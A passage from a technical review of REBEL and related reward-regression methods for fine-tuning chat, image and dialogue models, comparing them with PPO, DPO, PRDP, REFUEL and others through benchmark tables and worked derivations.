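The 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model also shows the risk of relying on reward scores. Its average reward of 2.40 was slightly above PPO's, but its win rate was 13.7 points lower and its divergence from π_0 was more than twice as large.

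### Sensitivity to the step size

Gao and colleagues present REBEL as easier to tune than PPO because it adds only one setting, η. They tried four values on summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter model:

| | η = 0.3 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 55.5 | 59.9 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| KL from π_0 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Reward | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2.44 | 1.76 |

REBEL beats PPO's 67.4% only at η = 1. At the other values, it scores 4.9 to 11.9 points lower than PPO.

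The dip in divergence at η = 2, from 29.0 to 16.9, is hard to explain because a larger η weakens the penalty on leaving π_t, so the policy should move further. The table gives no error bars, and one bad run could have caused the dip.

Across the four settings, reward rises steadily with divergence, by about 0.06 per unit. A straight line between the results for η = 2 and η = 1 gives a reward of 2.34 at PPO's divergence of 27.2, where PPO scored 2.37. In these runs, η seems to have affected how far the policy moved more than how much reward it gained per unit of divergence.

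### Two chat studies

Gao and colleagues evaluated chat models mainly on benchmarks in which another language model acts as judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4-Turbo, on 805 prompts. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives marks out of 10 for answers to 80 open-ended questions. Arena-Hard compares models' answers on more difficult prompts.

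| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 7.69 | 12.2 | 11.7 | – |
| with APA | 7.43 | 14.7 | 14.2 | – |
| with REBEL | 8.06 | 17.3 | 12.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.10 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| with DPO | 8.11 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| with REBEL, round 1 | 8.13 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| with REBEL, round 2 | 8.07 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
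| with REBEL, round 3 | 8.01 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

The OpenChat-3.5 study compared REBEL with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Another team had used APA to train the same base model with the same reward model and prompts, and released the result as Starling-LM-7B-alpha. REBEL scored higher on MT-Bench and on length-controlled AlpacaEval. APA scored higher on plain AlpacaEval, but only by 1.4 points, about one standard error of a single win rate. The average score across six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 68.3 for the base model and 68.4 after REBEL, so the training did not appear to reduce performance on these tests.

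The Llama-3 study is a cleaner test of the loss because DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. For each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, Gao and colleagues drew five answers from the model, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. REBEL scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but only 0.2 higher on the plain version, 0.5 on Arena-Hard and 0.02 on MT-Bench. Gao and colleagues trained each chat model only once, so differences this small may not reappear in a second run.

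The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues note that DPO reaches a length-controlled score of only about 28% when it trains on UltraFeedback's original answers and labels, compared with 44.9% on the model's own answers. An earlier version of their paper reported 30.1% for REBEL with the same base model. Both versions used the same loss, so REBEL's later gain of almost 20 points must come from other parts of the training setup.

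Two more rounds of REBEL, with fresh answers each time, gave mixed results. Plain AlpacaEval rose from 41.8% to 48.1%, but Arena-Hard fell from 34.5% to 30.0%, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 51.8% to 49.8%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Another possible cause is that these runs, unlike the summarisation runs, had no penalty for moving away from π_0, so each round could take the policy further into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

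### What a step size of a million means

Gao and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 because, they write, it gave the best results in all their experiments. For Llama-3, however, they set η to 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third.

The scale of the rewards explains part of this. The summarisation reward model gave human summaries scores between about −7 and 7, whereas ArmoRM's scores vary much less. When Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used ArmoRM to train a Llama model with DPO, the model's average score rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. If a typical reward gap is 0.04, then at η = 1 REBEL aims to raise the odds of the better answer over the worse one by only 4%. At η = 100, it aims for log-ratios that differ by 4, which raises the odds by a factor of 55.

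At η = 1,000,000, the log-ratios should differ by 40,000, which no realistic training run would approach. Divided by η, the difference in log-ratios stays close to zero throughout training and barely affects the error. The regression then acts as a policy gradient weighted by the reward gap, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the policy moves. The first-round result therefore supports weighting updates by the reward gap, but it provides little evidence on whether fitting log-ratios to a reachable target works better.

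### Later comparisons with DPO

Matrenok and colleagues compared the REBEL and DPO losses more broadly, using both as baselines when they introduced Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). They gave each method an equal tuning budget and trained 225 models per method, varying the base model, dataset, learning rate, penalty weight and source of the pairs. For REBEL on chat, they tried η = 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for the chat tasks and the average share of tests passed for LeetCode programming problems.

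| Base model and task | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

REBEL matched DPO in one setting and trailed it in the other four. The most surprising result is on LeetCode, where DPO did better even though it used only which of two programs passed more tests, while REBEL trained on the difference in their pass rates. This suggests that training on the size of the gap is not always an advantage.

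These results do not directly contradict the summarisation study, because Matrenok and colleagues ran REBEL for a single round with π_0 as a fixed reference. They tested its loss, without the fresh samples and moving reference of the full algorithm. But Gao and colleagues also ran a single round from π_0 when they compared REBEL with DPO on Llama-3, and they found a small advantage for REBEL that Matrenok and colleagues did not.

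In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO's log-ratios favoured longer answers, while REBEL's showed little length bias. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that this is because ArmoRM's developers had corrected its scores for length, and converting the scores to the win-or-lose labels that DPO uses discards part of the correction.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) reports slightly higher win rates for REBEL than for DPO. Sahu and Wells trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on one set of prompts and tested them on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. REBEL scored 73.8% and 75.0%, compared with 72.1% and 72.9% for DPO, with reported errors of about 1.5 points on each figure. A "win" means that training raised the log-probability of the human-preferred answer relative to the rejected one.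 No judge read new answers, so the win rates are weak evidence of the quality of what the models write. Both methods also lost reward when Sahu and Wells changed the mix of preferences between training and testing, the problem their own variants of REBEL addressed.

### Later comparisons with PPO

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared REBEL with PPO on mathematics. Several of them had also worked on REBEL, so the test is not independent, but here REBEL was a baseline for a newer method, A*-PO. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems, training time in hours, and peak memory use as a percentage of GPU memory.

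| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 57.0 | 10.8 | 42.6 |
| 1.5B | REBEL | 57.8 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| 1.5B | A*-PO | 57.8 | 6.9 | 41.6 |
| 3B | PPO | 65.8 | 13.6 | 55.0 |
| 3B | REBEL | 67.0 | 12.9 | 74.3 |
| 3B | A*-PO | 66.2 | 8.8 | 49.3 |
| 7B | PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 92.8 |
| 7B | REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 98.8 |
| 7B | A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 76.6 |

PPO and REBEL differ in accuracy by less than the sampling error of about two points. On three further sets of problems, REBEL was ahead in eight of nine comparisons, so it was at least as accurate as PPO overall. It also ended closer to the starting model than PPO did at all three model sizes, whereas on summaries it ended further away. When rewards are only 0 or 1, all non-zero reward gaps are the same size, so REBEL's use of gap size could not have helped it here.

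In the summarisation study, REBEL was faster and used less memory than PPO and RLOO with four completions. It needed about as much time and memory as iterative DPO or RLOO with two completions. PPO used more memory because of its critic. In the mathematics runs, however, REBEL used more memory than PPO, which Brantley and colleagues attribute to processing two completions at once in each update. Length probably explains the change, because backpropagation needs more memory for longer sequences. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, while the mathematics runs allowed a context of 1,024. At a context of 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory, and Brantley and colleagues left it out.

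A trainer could avoid this overhead without changing the loss by first computing the error for a pair and then backpropagating through each completion separately. This would require an extra forward pass.

### Fitting rewards without pairs

A*-PO and QRPO avoid the problem by fitting the log-ratio of a single completion, rather than a pair, to its reward. This requires a value for the normaliser Z(x).

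A*-PO estimates Z(x) before training by drawing eight completions per prompt from π_0 and averaging exp(η r). Brantley and colleagues used η = 2 for this step, so with rewards of 0 and 1 each term is either 1 or 7.4, and a small sample gives a usable average. With continuous rewards and a larger η, rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with η = 10 and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. In *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), which adapts REBEL's regression to video models, fitting raw rewards with a sampled estimate of Z(x) performed worse than fitting each completion's advantage within a group.

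QRPO changes the reward so that Z(x) has an exact formula. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the fraction of π_0's completions to the same prompt that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards looked like, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(ηt) dt = (e^η − 1)/η.

The trainer still has to estimate the quantiles, but one to three sampled completions per prompt were enough for the chat results above. The optimal policy also changes, because quantiles keep the order of the rewards but not their spacing.

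### Does fitting a target help?

Kaddour's *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this question more directly, though without REBEL or DPO. The method draws a group of completions, applies the exact step to their relative probabilities using standardised rewards, and trains the policy to match the result. In one task, a small transformer had to reverse a sequence of ten binary tokens and received a reward only if the whole answer was correct. With eight completions per prompt, the method ended with an error rate of 7.4%, and GRPO with 50.4%. PPO, with the same number of prompts but one completion for each, stayed above 95%.

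Kaddour then kept the same groups and the same standardised rewards, but used the rewards to weight an ordinary policy gradient instead of matching a target. The error rate rose above 99%. On easier tasks the methods differed much less. The failure is relevant to REBEL because REBEL runs with very large η also amount to weighting a gradient. No one has shown that the same failure occurs in large language models trained with REBEL. Comparing reachable and unreachable targets on the same chat data would be the natural test.

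## Image generators and dialogues: completions produced in several steps

The chat and summarisation experiments treated a completion as one uninterrupted reply. An image generator reaches a picture through a series of small random changes, and a chat model builds a conversation over several turns, with a user's messages in between. The pair equation extends to both cases. For images, the completion becomes the whole series of changes. For dialogues, the reward gap is between two ways the same conversation could end.

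### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The picture with k steps to go is z_k, so z_K is the starting noise and z_0 is the finished image. At each step, a neural network takes the current picture and the prompt x and outputs a mean, m_θ(z_k, x), for the next picture. The sampler then draws z_{k−1} from a normal distribution with that mean and a fixed variance σ_k².

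No one can compute the probability of the finished image, because countless series of pictures could end in it and the calculation would have to add them all up. A trainer who keeps the whole series, called the trajectory, does not need that sum. Treat the trajectory y = (z_K, …, z_0) as the completion. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

ln π_θ(y|x) = ln p(z_K) + Σ_k ln π_θ(z_{k−1}|z_k, x).

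This is the same kind of sum as the one over tokens in a text. The starting noise has the same distribution p under every policy, so it cancels in the log-ratio, as do the constants of the normal distributions. With the starting model π_0 as the reference policy, what remains is

ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) = Σ_k [ ‖z_{k−1} − m_0(z_k, x)‖² − ‖z_{k−1} − m_θ(z_k, x)‖² ] / (2σ_k²).

A step therefore adds to the log-ratio if training has moved the predicted mean closer to the picture the sampler drew. Suppose that, for one number in the picture, the old mean was 0.50, the new mean is 0.52, σ is 0.1 and the sampler drew 0.56. That number adds (0.06² − 0.04²)/0.02 = 0.1 to the log-ratio.

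Gao and colleagues apply REBEL to image generation by treating the whole trajectory as a single action. They can do this because all the randomness comes from the policy's own draws. The reward depends only on the finished image.

### What changes when the completion is a trajectory

The KL penalty now compares distributions over trajectories. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, prove that this divergence is never smaller than the one between the distributions over finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) makes the same point about a newer kind of image generator. But the stricter penalty does not change the ideal solution, because the exact step multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(η r)/Z(x), which is the same for all trajectories that end in the same image. Adding up the probabilities of those trajectories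 gives the exact step for images.

A real denoiser may not reach that solution. The exact step would favour starting noise that tends to lead to good images, but the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same distribution. The mismatch is small if the later random steps erase nearly all trace of the starting noise. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues with a noise schedule that removes this bias.

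### PRDP and REBEL, term by term

Proximal Reward Difference Prediction (PRDP) appeared in February 2024, two months before REBEL. For two trajectories y and y' from the same prompt, it minimises

[ ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) − ln(π_θ(y'|x)/π_0(y'|x)) − η (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ]².

REBEL's loss has the same three terms, but they differ in detail:

| | PRDP | REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy in the log-ratios | Starting model π_0 | Latest iterate π_t |
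| What the loss fits | Log-ratios to η times the reward gap | Log-ratios divided by η to the reward gap |
| Pairs | All pairs among 8 or 16 images from a recent copy of the model | One completion from π_t, one from μ |
| Limit on each update | Clipping | None beyond the loss itself |

Multiplying REBEL's loss by η² moves η to the other side without changing the solution. The reference policy does affect the solution, because PRDP's target stays fixed while REBEL's changes at each iteration.

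Let e be a trajectory's log-ratio minus η times its reward. The average of (e − e')² over all pairs in a group is twice the sample variance of e, so PRDP's unclipped loss is lowest when e has the same value, whatever it is, for every image of a prompt. The group's average of e takes the place of −ln Z(x).

### Why PRDP needs clipping

Small changes in an image model can add up to a large change in the policy. Stable Diffusion v1.4, which Deng and colleagues trained, represents a picture as 16,384 numbers. If an update shifts every predicted mean by 1% of σ_k, the KL divergence is about 0.8 for one step and 41 for a 50-step trajectory.

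PRDP therefore applies PPO's clipping to each denoising step. It clips the step's log-ratio to within ε of its value under the copy of the model that made the images. It then computes the squared error with and without clipping, and uses the larger of the two as the loss. Like the minimum in PPO's objective, this stops the update for a pair that has moved far enough towards its target but still corrects one that has moved away.

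Without clipping, training soon produced meaningless noise, even with only 45 prompts. Deng and colleagues report that large-scale training also needs the clip. This is puzzling because their settings for the large runs list one gradient step per batch. When that step is taken, the model is still identical to the copy that made the images, so every log-ratio is in the middle of its allowed range and the clip should have no effect. Perhaps the code split each batch into several updates.

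### Results on 45 prompts and on 100,000

The main comparison is with DDPO, an earlier method that applies PPO's clipped objective to the denoising steps. In the small study, both methods ran for 100 rounds on prompts of the form "A painting of a" followed by an animal. In the large one, they ran for 1,000 rounds on more than 100,000 varied prompts. Each round used 512 images. Separate runs used rewards from HPSv2 and PickScore, two models trained on human choices between images. The table gives average scores under the reward used in training, with Stable Diffusion before fine-tuning as the starting point.

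| Test prompts | HPSv2: start | DDPO | PRDP | PickScore: start | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study, training prompts | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| Large study, training prompts | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| Large study, new Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 | 0.2082 | 0.1992 | 0.2344 |
| Large study, new painting prompts | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 | 0.2059 | 0.2124 | 0.2448 |
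| Large study, new photo prompts | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 | 0.2172 | 0.1780 | 0.2387 |

DDPO and PRDP performed similarly on 45 prompts. On the large set, DDPO mostly scored below the starting model, while PRDP scored above it on every group of prompts, including those not used in training.

Deng and colleagues trace DDPO's failure to its baseline. DDPO keeps a running average of the rewards for each prompt, but with 512 prompts a round drawn from 100,000, each prompt comes up only about five times in the run. DDPO then falls back on an average across all prompts, which mixes easy prompts with hard ones. When Deng and colleagues removed the per-prompt averages in the small study, DDPO became unstable there too. PRDP avoids the problem because it compares images generated from the same prompt.

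This explanation also weakens the case for regression itself. A policy gradient could get a per-prompt baseline by drawing eight images for each prompt, as PRDP did, but Deng and colleagues did not test a policy gradient with such a baseline. Their step sizes weaken the case further. In the large HPSv2 run, η was about 333,000, so a reward gap of 0.01, a fifth of the total improvement on the training prompts, set a target of 3,333 for the difference in log-ratios. The published code also averages the log-ratios over the 50 steps, whereas the formula sums them, which multiplies the effective η by another 50. As in REBEL's first round on Llama-3, training was unlikely to get near such a target, and the loss acted mainly as a policy gradient weighted by the reward gap. Using π_0 or π_t as the reference then makes little difference.

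Generating new images during training also helped. For comparison, Deng and colleagues drew 51,200 images from the starting model in advance and trained on them with the same number of gradient steps. Training on new images ran for 100 rounds and overtook this version after about 10.

The KL penalty mattered in a test with an easily exploited reward, the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is without reference to the prompt. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, ended up producing similar images for every animal, and so did PRDP at η = 10. At η = 0.1, PRDP raised the aesthetic score and its images still matched their prompts, as measured by HPSv2 and PickScore.

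### REBEL's image experiment

Gao and colleagues used the same aesthetic predictor, which scores images from 1 to 10, as the reward for REBEL. Their policy was a latent consistency model, a generator trained to do what a diffusion model does in far fewer steps, here eight. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The baseline was a clipped policy gradient that they call PPO, though it had no critic. They ran both methods with the same number of images and gradient steps, using three random seeds for each.

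REBEL's score rose faster at the beginning, but the two methods finished at similar levels. REBEL's learning rate was three times as high, which may explain part of its faster start. Gao and colleagues also noticed lusher backgrounds in REBEL's pictures, but they measured only the reward used in training. That reward ignores the prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether the images still showed the right animals as well as before. The experiment is evidence that the regression works on denoising trajectories, but only weakly supports the claim that it works better than clipping.

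### Image training in 2025 and 2026

Many recent image generators are flow models. A flow model learns a velocity, the direction in which each noisy picture should move, and follows it from noise to image without adding randomness. Its steps therefore have no probabilities to use in a log-ratio. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which McAllister and colleagues describe as the state of the art before their own work, add noise at every step so that each step has a probability. They then apply GRPO, whose group average provides the per-prompt baseline that DDPO lacked at scale.

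McAllister and colleagues object that this rewards or penalises every random nudge along the way, including the many that didn't affect the result. Their method instead starts a pair of trajectories from the same noise, perturbs them slightly so that the finished images differ in detail, and subtracts one image from the other. Training then shifts the velocity along both trajectories in the direction of that difference, scaled by the reward gap. The method weights its updates by the gap, as RLOO does with two completions, but it does not compute log-ratios or set a target for them.

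McAllister and colleagues compared the method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the KL penalty switched off for both. After 200 rounds, Flow-GRPO scored 71.1 on a separate test of how well images match their prompts. A better way of adding the noise raised this to 76.7, and replacing the policy gradient with image differences raised it to 82.1. The full method reached a given reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and 5 times faster with 10. Inefficient code in Flow-GRPO accounts for some of this difference, but they estimate that the method would still be faster without it.

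Other methods avoid trajectories. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, contrast good and bad images within the ordinary training loss for flow models, so they need to store only the finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* describes a simpler related method that trains the model on its own images, weighting each by its advantage. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) uses differentiable rewards and subtracts an image's score with negative keywords from its score with positive ones.

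None of these methods regresses differences in log-ratios on reward gaps, and McAllister and colleagues' review of the field does not mention PRDP. Comparing images generated from the same prompt has become common, but on this evidence the regression has not become a standard tool for image generation. One likely reason is that computing the log-ratio takes a lot of memory and compute, because the trainer must store every step of a trajectory and run the network on each.

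### Why recorded dialogues mislead a chat model

A common way to train on dialogues is to take a recorded conversation, treat everything up to the last user message as the prompt, and optimise only the final reply. The single-reply loss then applies unchanged. But another model, or an older version of the same one, wrote the earlier replies in the record. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, and the training data may contain nothing like them. Because of this mismatch, known as covariate shift, a low error on recorded conversations does not guarantee good replies late in a conversation where the model also wrote the earlier ones.

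Treating a whole conversation as one completion, as with a denoising trajectory, does not quite work either. The log-ratio is still a sum over the model's turns, because the user's messages have the same probability under both policies and cancel. But the exact step would also make the user more likely to send messages that lead to high rewards, and the model cannot control what the user sends.

### REFUEL: branching from one point in a dialogue

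Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, deal with both problems in a method called REFUEL, which several of REBEL's developers helped to write. In each iteration it works as follows:

1. The current policy π_t talks to a user, real or simulated, up to a randomly chosen turn. Call the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, the history s.
2. The policy draws two replies, y and y', to the same history.
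3. The policy and the user continue each branch separately to the end of the conversation.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations, giving R and R'.
5. The trainer fits the policy by minimising the average of

[ (1/η) ( ln(π_θ(y|s)/π_t(y|s)) − ln(π_θ(y'|s)/π_t(y'|s)) ) − (R − R') ]².

Only the two replies at the branching point enter the log-ratios, and everything after them affects the loss through the final scores. With text, the trainer can easily return to an earlier point by feeding the partial conversation back into the model.

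The target is noisy because the rest of the conversation is random. Let Q(s,y) be the average final reward if the model gives reply y and then continues under π_t. Suppose one reply leads to a score of 3 or 1 with equal chance, and the other to 2 or 0. The Q-values are 2 and 1. A single pair of branches may show a gap of 1, 3, −1 or 1, but the average is 1, the correct difference. Least squares fits averages, so with enough data the regression targets the gap in Q-values. Its exact solution is

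π_{t+1}(y|s) = π_t(y|s) exp(η Q(s,y)) / Z(s),

and Z(s) cancels because both replies share a history. REFUEL thus gets by without a critic, which would otherwise have to estimate Q. The price is that it must generate the rest of the conversation twice.

### The guarantee for dialogues

The theorem extends REBEL's to conversations of H turns. If training starts from a uniform policy and η is suitable, at least one of the T policies falls short of a chosen policy π* by at most a constant times

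H √(1/T) + H √(C_s C_y ε).

Here ε is the mean squared error in fitting gaps in Q-values, measured on the policy's own conversations. C_y is the concentrability coefficient for replies, with π_t in place of μ, and C_s is its counterpart for histories. Both coefficients must stay bounded in every iteration.

C_s can become very large because ratios multiply over replies as they do over tokens. If π* can be six times as likely as π_t to give each reply, the ratio for a history with four earlier replies can reach 6⁴ = 1,296. With H = 5 and ε = 0.001, the second term is then about 14 before the constant, compared with 0.08 for a single reply with the same C_y. The guarantee is useful only if the policy already has a reasonable chance of producing the conversations that π* would.

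Gao, Zhan and colleagues also show that pairs make the fitting problem easier than in earlier analyses of NPG. Those analyses assume that the policy's features can predict Q itself, whereas REFUEL only requires them to predict the difference in Q between replies to the same history. For example, if every reply to a history leads to a reward of 1 and all the features are zero, a linear prediction of Q is wrong by 1, but the predicted difference between any two replies is zero, which is correct.

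### Results turn by turn

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and the policy was Llama-3-8B. Conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, and lasted up to five turns. The reward model, ArmoRM, scored the whole conversation. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts, and the table gives the win rate at each turn.

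The baselines used the losses of REBEL, DPO and RLOO. They differed in whether they trained on recorded histories or histories from the current policy, and in whether they optimised only the last reply or a reply at any turn. The table includes the best DPO and RLOO versions by average score.

| Method | Histories | Reply trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
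| RLOO | Recorded | Any | 56.2 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| DPO | Own | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Recorded | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Recorded | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 1 | Own | Any | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
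| REFUEL, round 2 | Own | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The pattern fits the covariate shift explanation. REBEL trained on recorded histories and last replies did well at the first turn, but its win rate fell below 50% by the fourth. Switching to the policy's own histories raised the win rate at turn 5 from 48.4% to 57.8%. Training on replies at every turn then raised the average win rate by 2.4 points, mostly through gains at turns 3 and 4. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so the first improvement is clear but the second is less certain.

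Gao, Zhan and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. It led by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5, but these leads are little more than the sampling error of the difference between two scores. Llama-3.1-70B was well ahead at the first two turns and on average.

A second experiment took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so they could not depend on what the model wrote. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, and the best REBEL version won 80.2%. On UltraInteract the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%, though REFUEL also moved further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 93 compared with 63. Training at any turn, with the earlier turns taken from recorded dialogues, did badly on UltraInteract, with win rates of 34.4% for REBEL and 33.3% for RLOO.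 Since both losses did similarly badly, the data are a more likely cause than the choice of loss.

The experiments give better evidence about where to get the data than about which loss to use. Gao, Zhan and colleagues note that branching would work with other pairwise losses, but none of their baselines combines DPO's loss with the policy's own histories and training at every turn. They also left out PPO because of the memory its critic needs, so it remains open whether REFUEL matches methods that learn Q with a separate network. No human users took part in either experiment.

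## Offline data and samples from older copies of the model

Generating completions is one of the most compute-intensive parts of training a reasoning model. A trainer can use compute more efficiently by reusing recorded completions, or by letting an older copy of the model generate new ones while the newest copy learns. The pair equation allows both, but a network fits it only approximately, so the source of the completions still affects what the model learns.

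### Choosing the second completion

REBEL draws one completion of each pair from π_t and the other from the base distribution μ. The loss uses each completion's probability under the new and old policies, but not under μ. The second completion can therefore come from a person or from a model that the trainer cannot run.

| Choice of μ | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | May contain good answers that the model would almost never write | Does not grow or adapt during training |
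| Supervised model | Gives fresh completions for any prompt, in the style of its training data | The trainer has to run another model |
| Current policy π_t | Needs no other data or model | Coverage can shrink as training changes π_t |
| Best of N completions from π_t | Raises the probability of an optimal completion by a factor of up to N | Each pair needs N + 1 completions |

A better μ improves the bound in Theorem 1 by lowering the concentrability coefficient C. Suppose the current policy π_t finds an optimal completion one time in six, and π* is the same policy restricted to its optimal completions. C is 6 if μ = π_t, but falls to 1.9 if μ is the best of four draws from π_t, which is optimal 52% of the time. With a mean squared fitting error ε of 0.001, this reduces the bound's second term, √(10Cε), from 0.24 to 0.14.

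Best-of-N sampling helps much less when the model almost never succeeds. If one draw in a million is optimal, taking the best of four still leaves C at about 250,000. A dataset in which half the answers are optimal could lower C to 2. But the theorem takes the fitting error as given, and recorded answers that are very different from the model's own may be harder to fit.

Gao and colleagues did not test this use of offline data. In their experiments the model itself generated both completions, so the argument for mixing in completions from elsewhere is theoretical.

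### What offline DPO needs from its data

DPO takes both completions from a fixed dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that such offline methods need global coverage, meaning the data must cover the completions of every possible policy. A reinforcement-learning method that also samples from its current policy needs coverage only of policies close to the reference policy.

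For example, suppose a prompt has three possible completions, and the starting model π_0 gives A a probability of 0.5, C a probability of 0.4999, and a harmful completion B a probability of 0.0001. C is the best completion. The data cover the best policy well, with a concentrability coefficient of 2, but a dataset of 1,000 pairs drawn from π_0 will contain no example of B about 82% of the time. If B is absent, DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and C. A policy that answers B 90% of the time then has the lowest possible loss, as long as it divides the other 10% between A and C in the right proportion. Covering that policy as well would require a coefficient of about 10,000.

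This policy cannot maximise an objective with a KL penalty measured on completions sampled from the policy being trained, because its divergence from π_0 is about 8. The policy that does maximise the objective must score at least as well as π_0, whose penalty is zero, so its divergence from π_0 is at most η times the range of the learned reward. With rewards between 0 and 2 and η = 1, that limit is 2. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its loss measures log-ratios only on completions in the dataset.

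Song, Swamy and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. It applies DPO's loss to the recorded comparisons and adds a KL penalty that the trainer estimates from fresh completions, which need no labels or reward model. In the example, nine in ten fresh completions would be B, each with a log-ratio of 9.1, and the penalty would push B's probability back down. HyPO did better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts. However, the penalty pulls the probabilities of good and bad new completions alike back towards their values under π_0.

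### Replacing the normaliser with a baseline

Another way to save on generation is to fit one completion at a time. Write V(x) for (1/η) ln Z(x), the term that pairing removes. The trainer can minimise the average of

[ (1/η) ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − r(x,y) + b(x) ]²,

where b(x) is a baseline that stands in for V(x). If b(x) = V(x), the exact step gives zero loss.

Huang and colleagues trace this loss to Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2, two language models from Moonshot AI. The Kimi baseline is the average reward of completions sampled from π_t for the same prompt. This average is easy to estimate, but it is below V(x) unless all the rewards are equal. In the three-completion example used throughout, with η = 1, the average reward is 0.90 and V is 1.143.

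The difference of 0.243 is the KL divergence from the old policy to the exact step. More generally, Huang and colleagues show that the Kimi loss equals the mean squared error of the fitted advantages plus an extra term,

(1/η²) × KL(π_t ‖ π_θ)², averaged over prompts.

This term pulls the policy back towards π_t. In the example, the exact step gives probabilities of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, with an expected reward of 1.38. The best policy under the Kimi loss has probabilities of 0.469, 0.114 and 0.417, with an expected reward of 1.30. A smaller η reduces the bias quickly, because the added squared error grows with at most the fourth power of η, but training then needs more iterations.

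The alternative is to estimate V(x) itself from G sampled rewards:

V̂(x) = (1/η) ln[ (1/G) Σ_i exp(η r_i) ].

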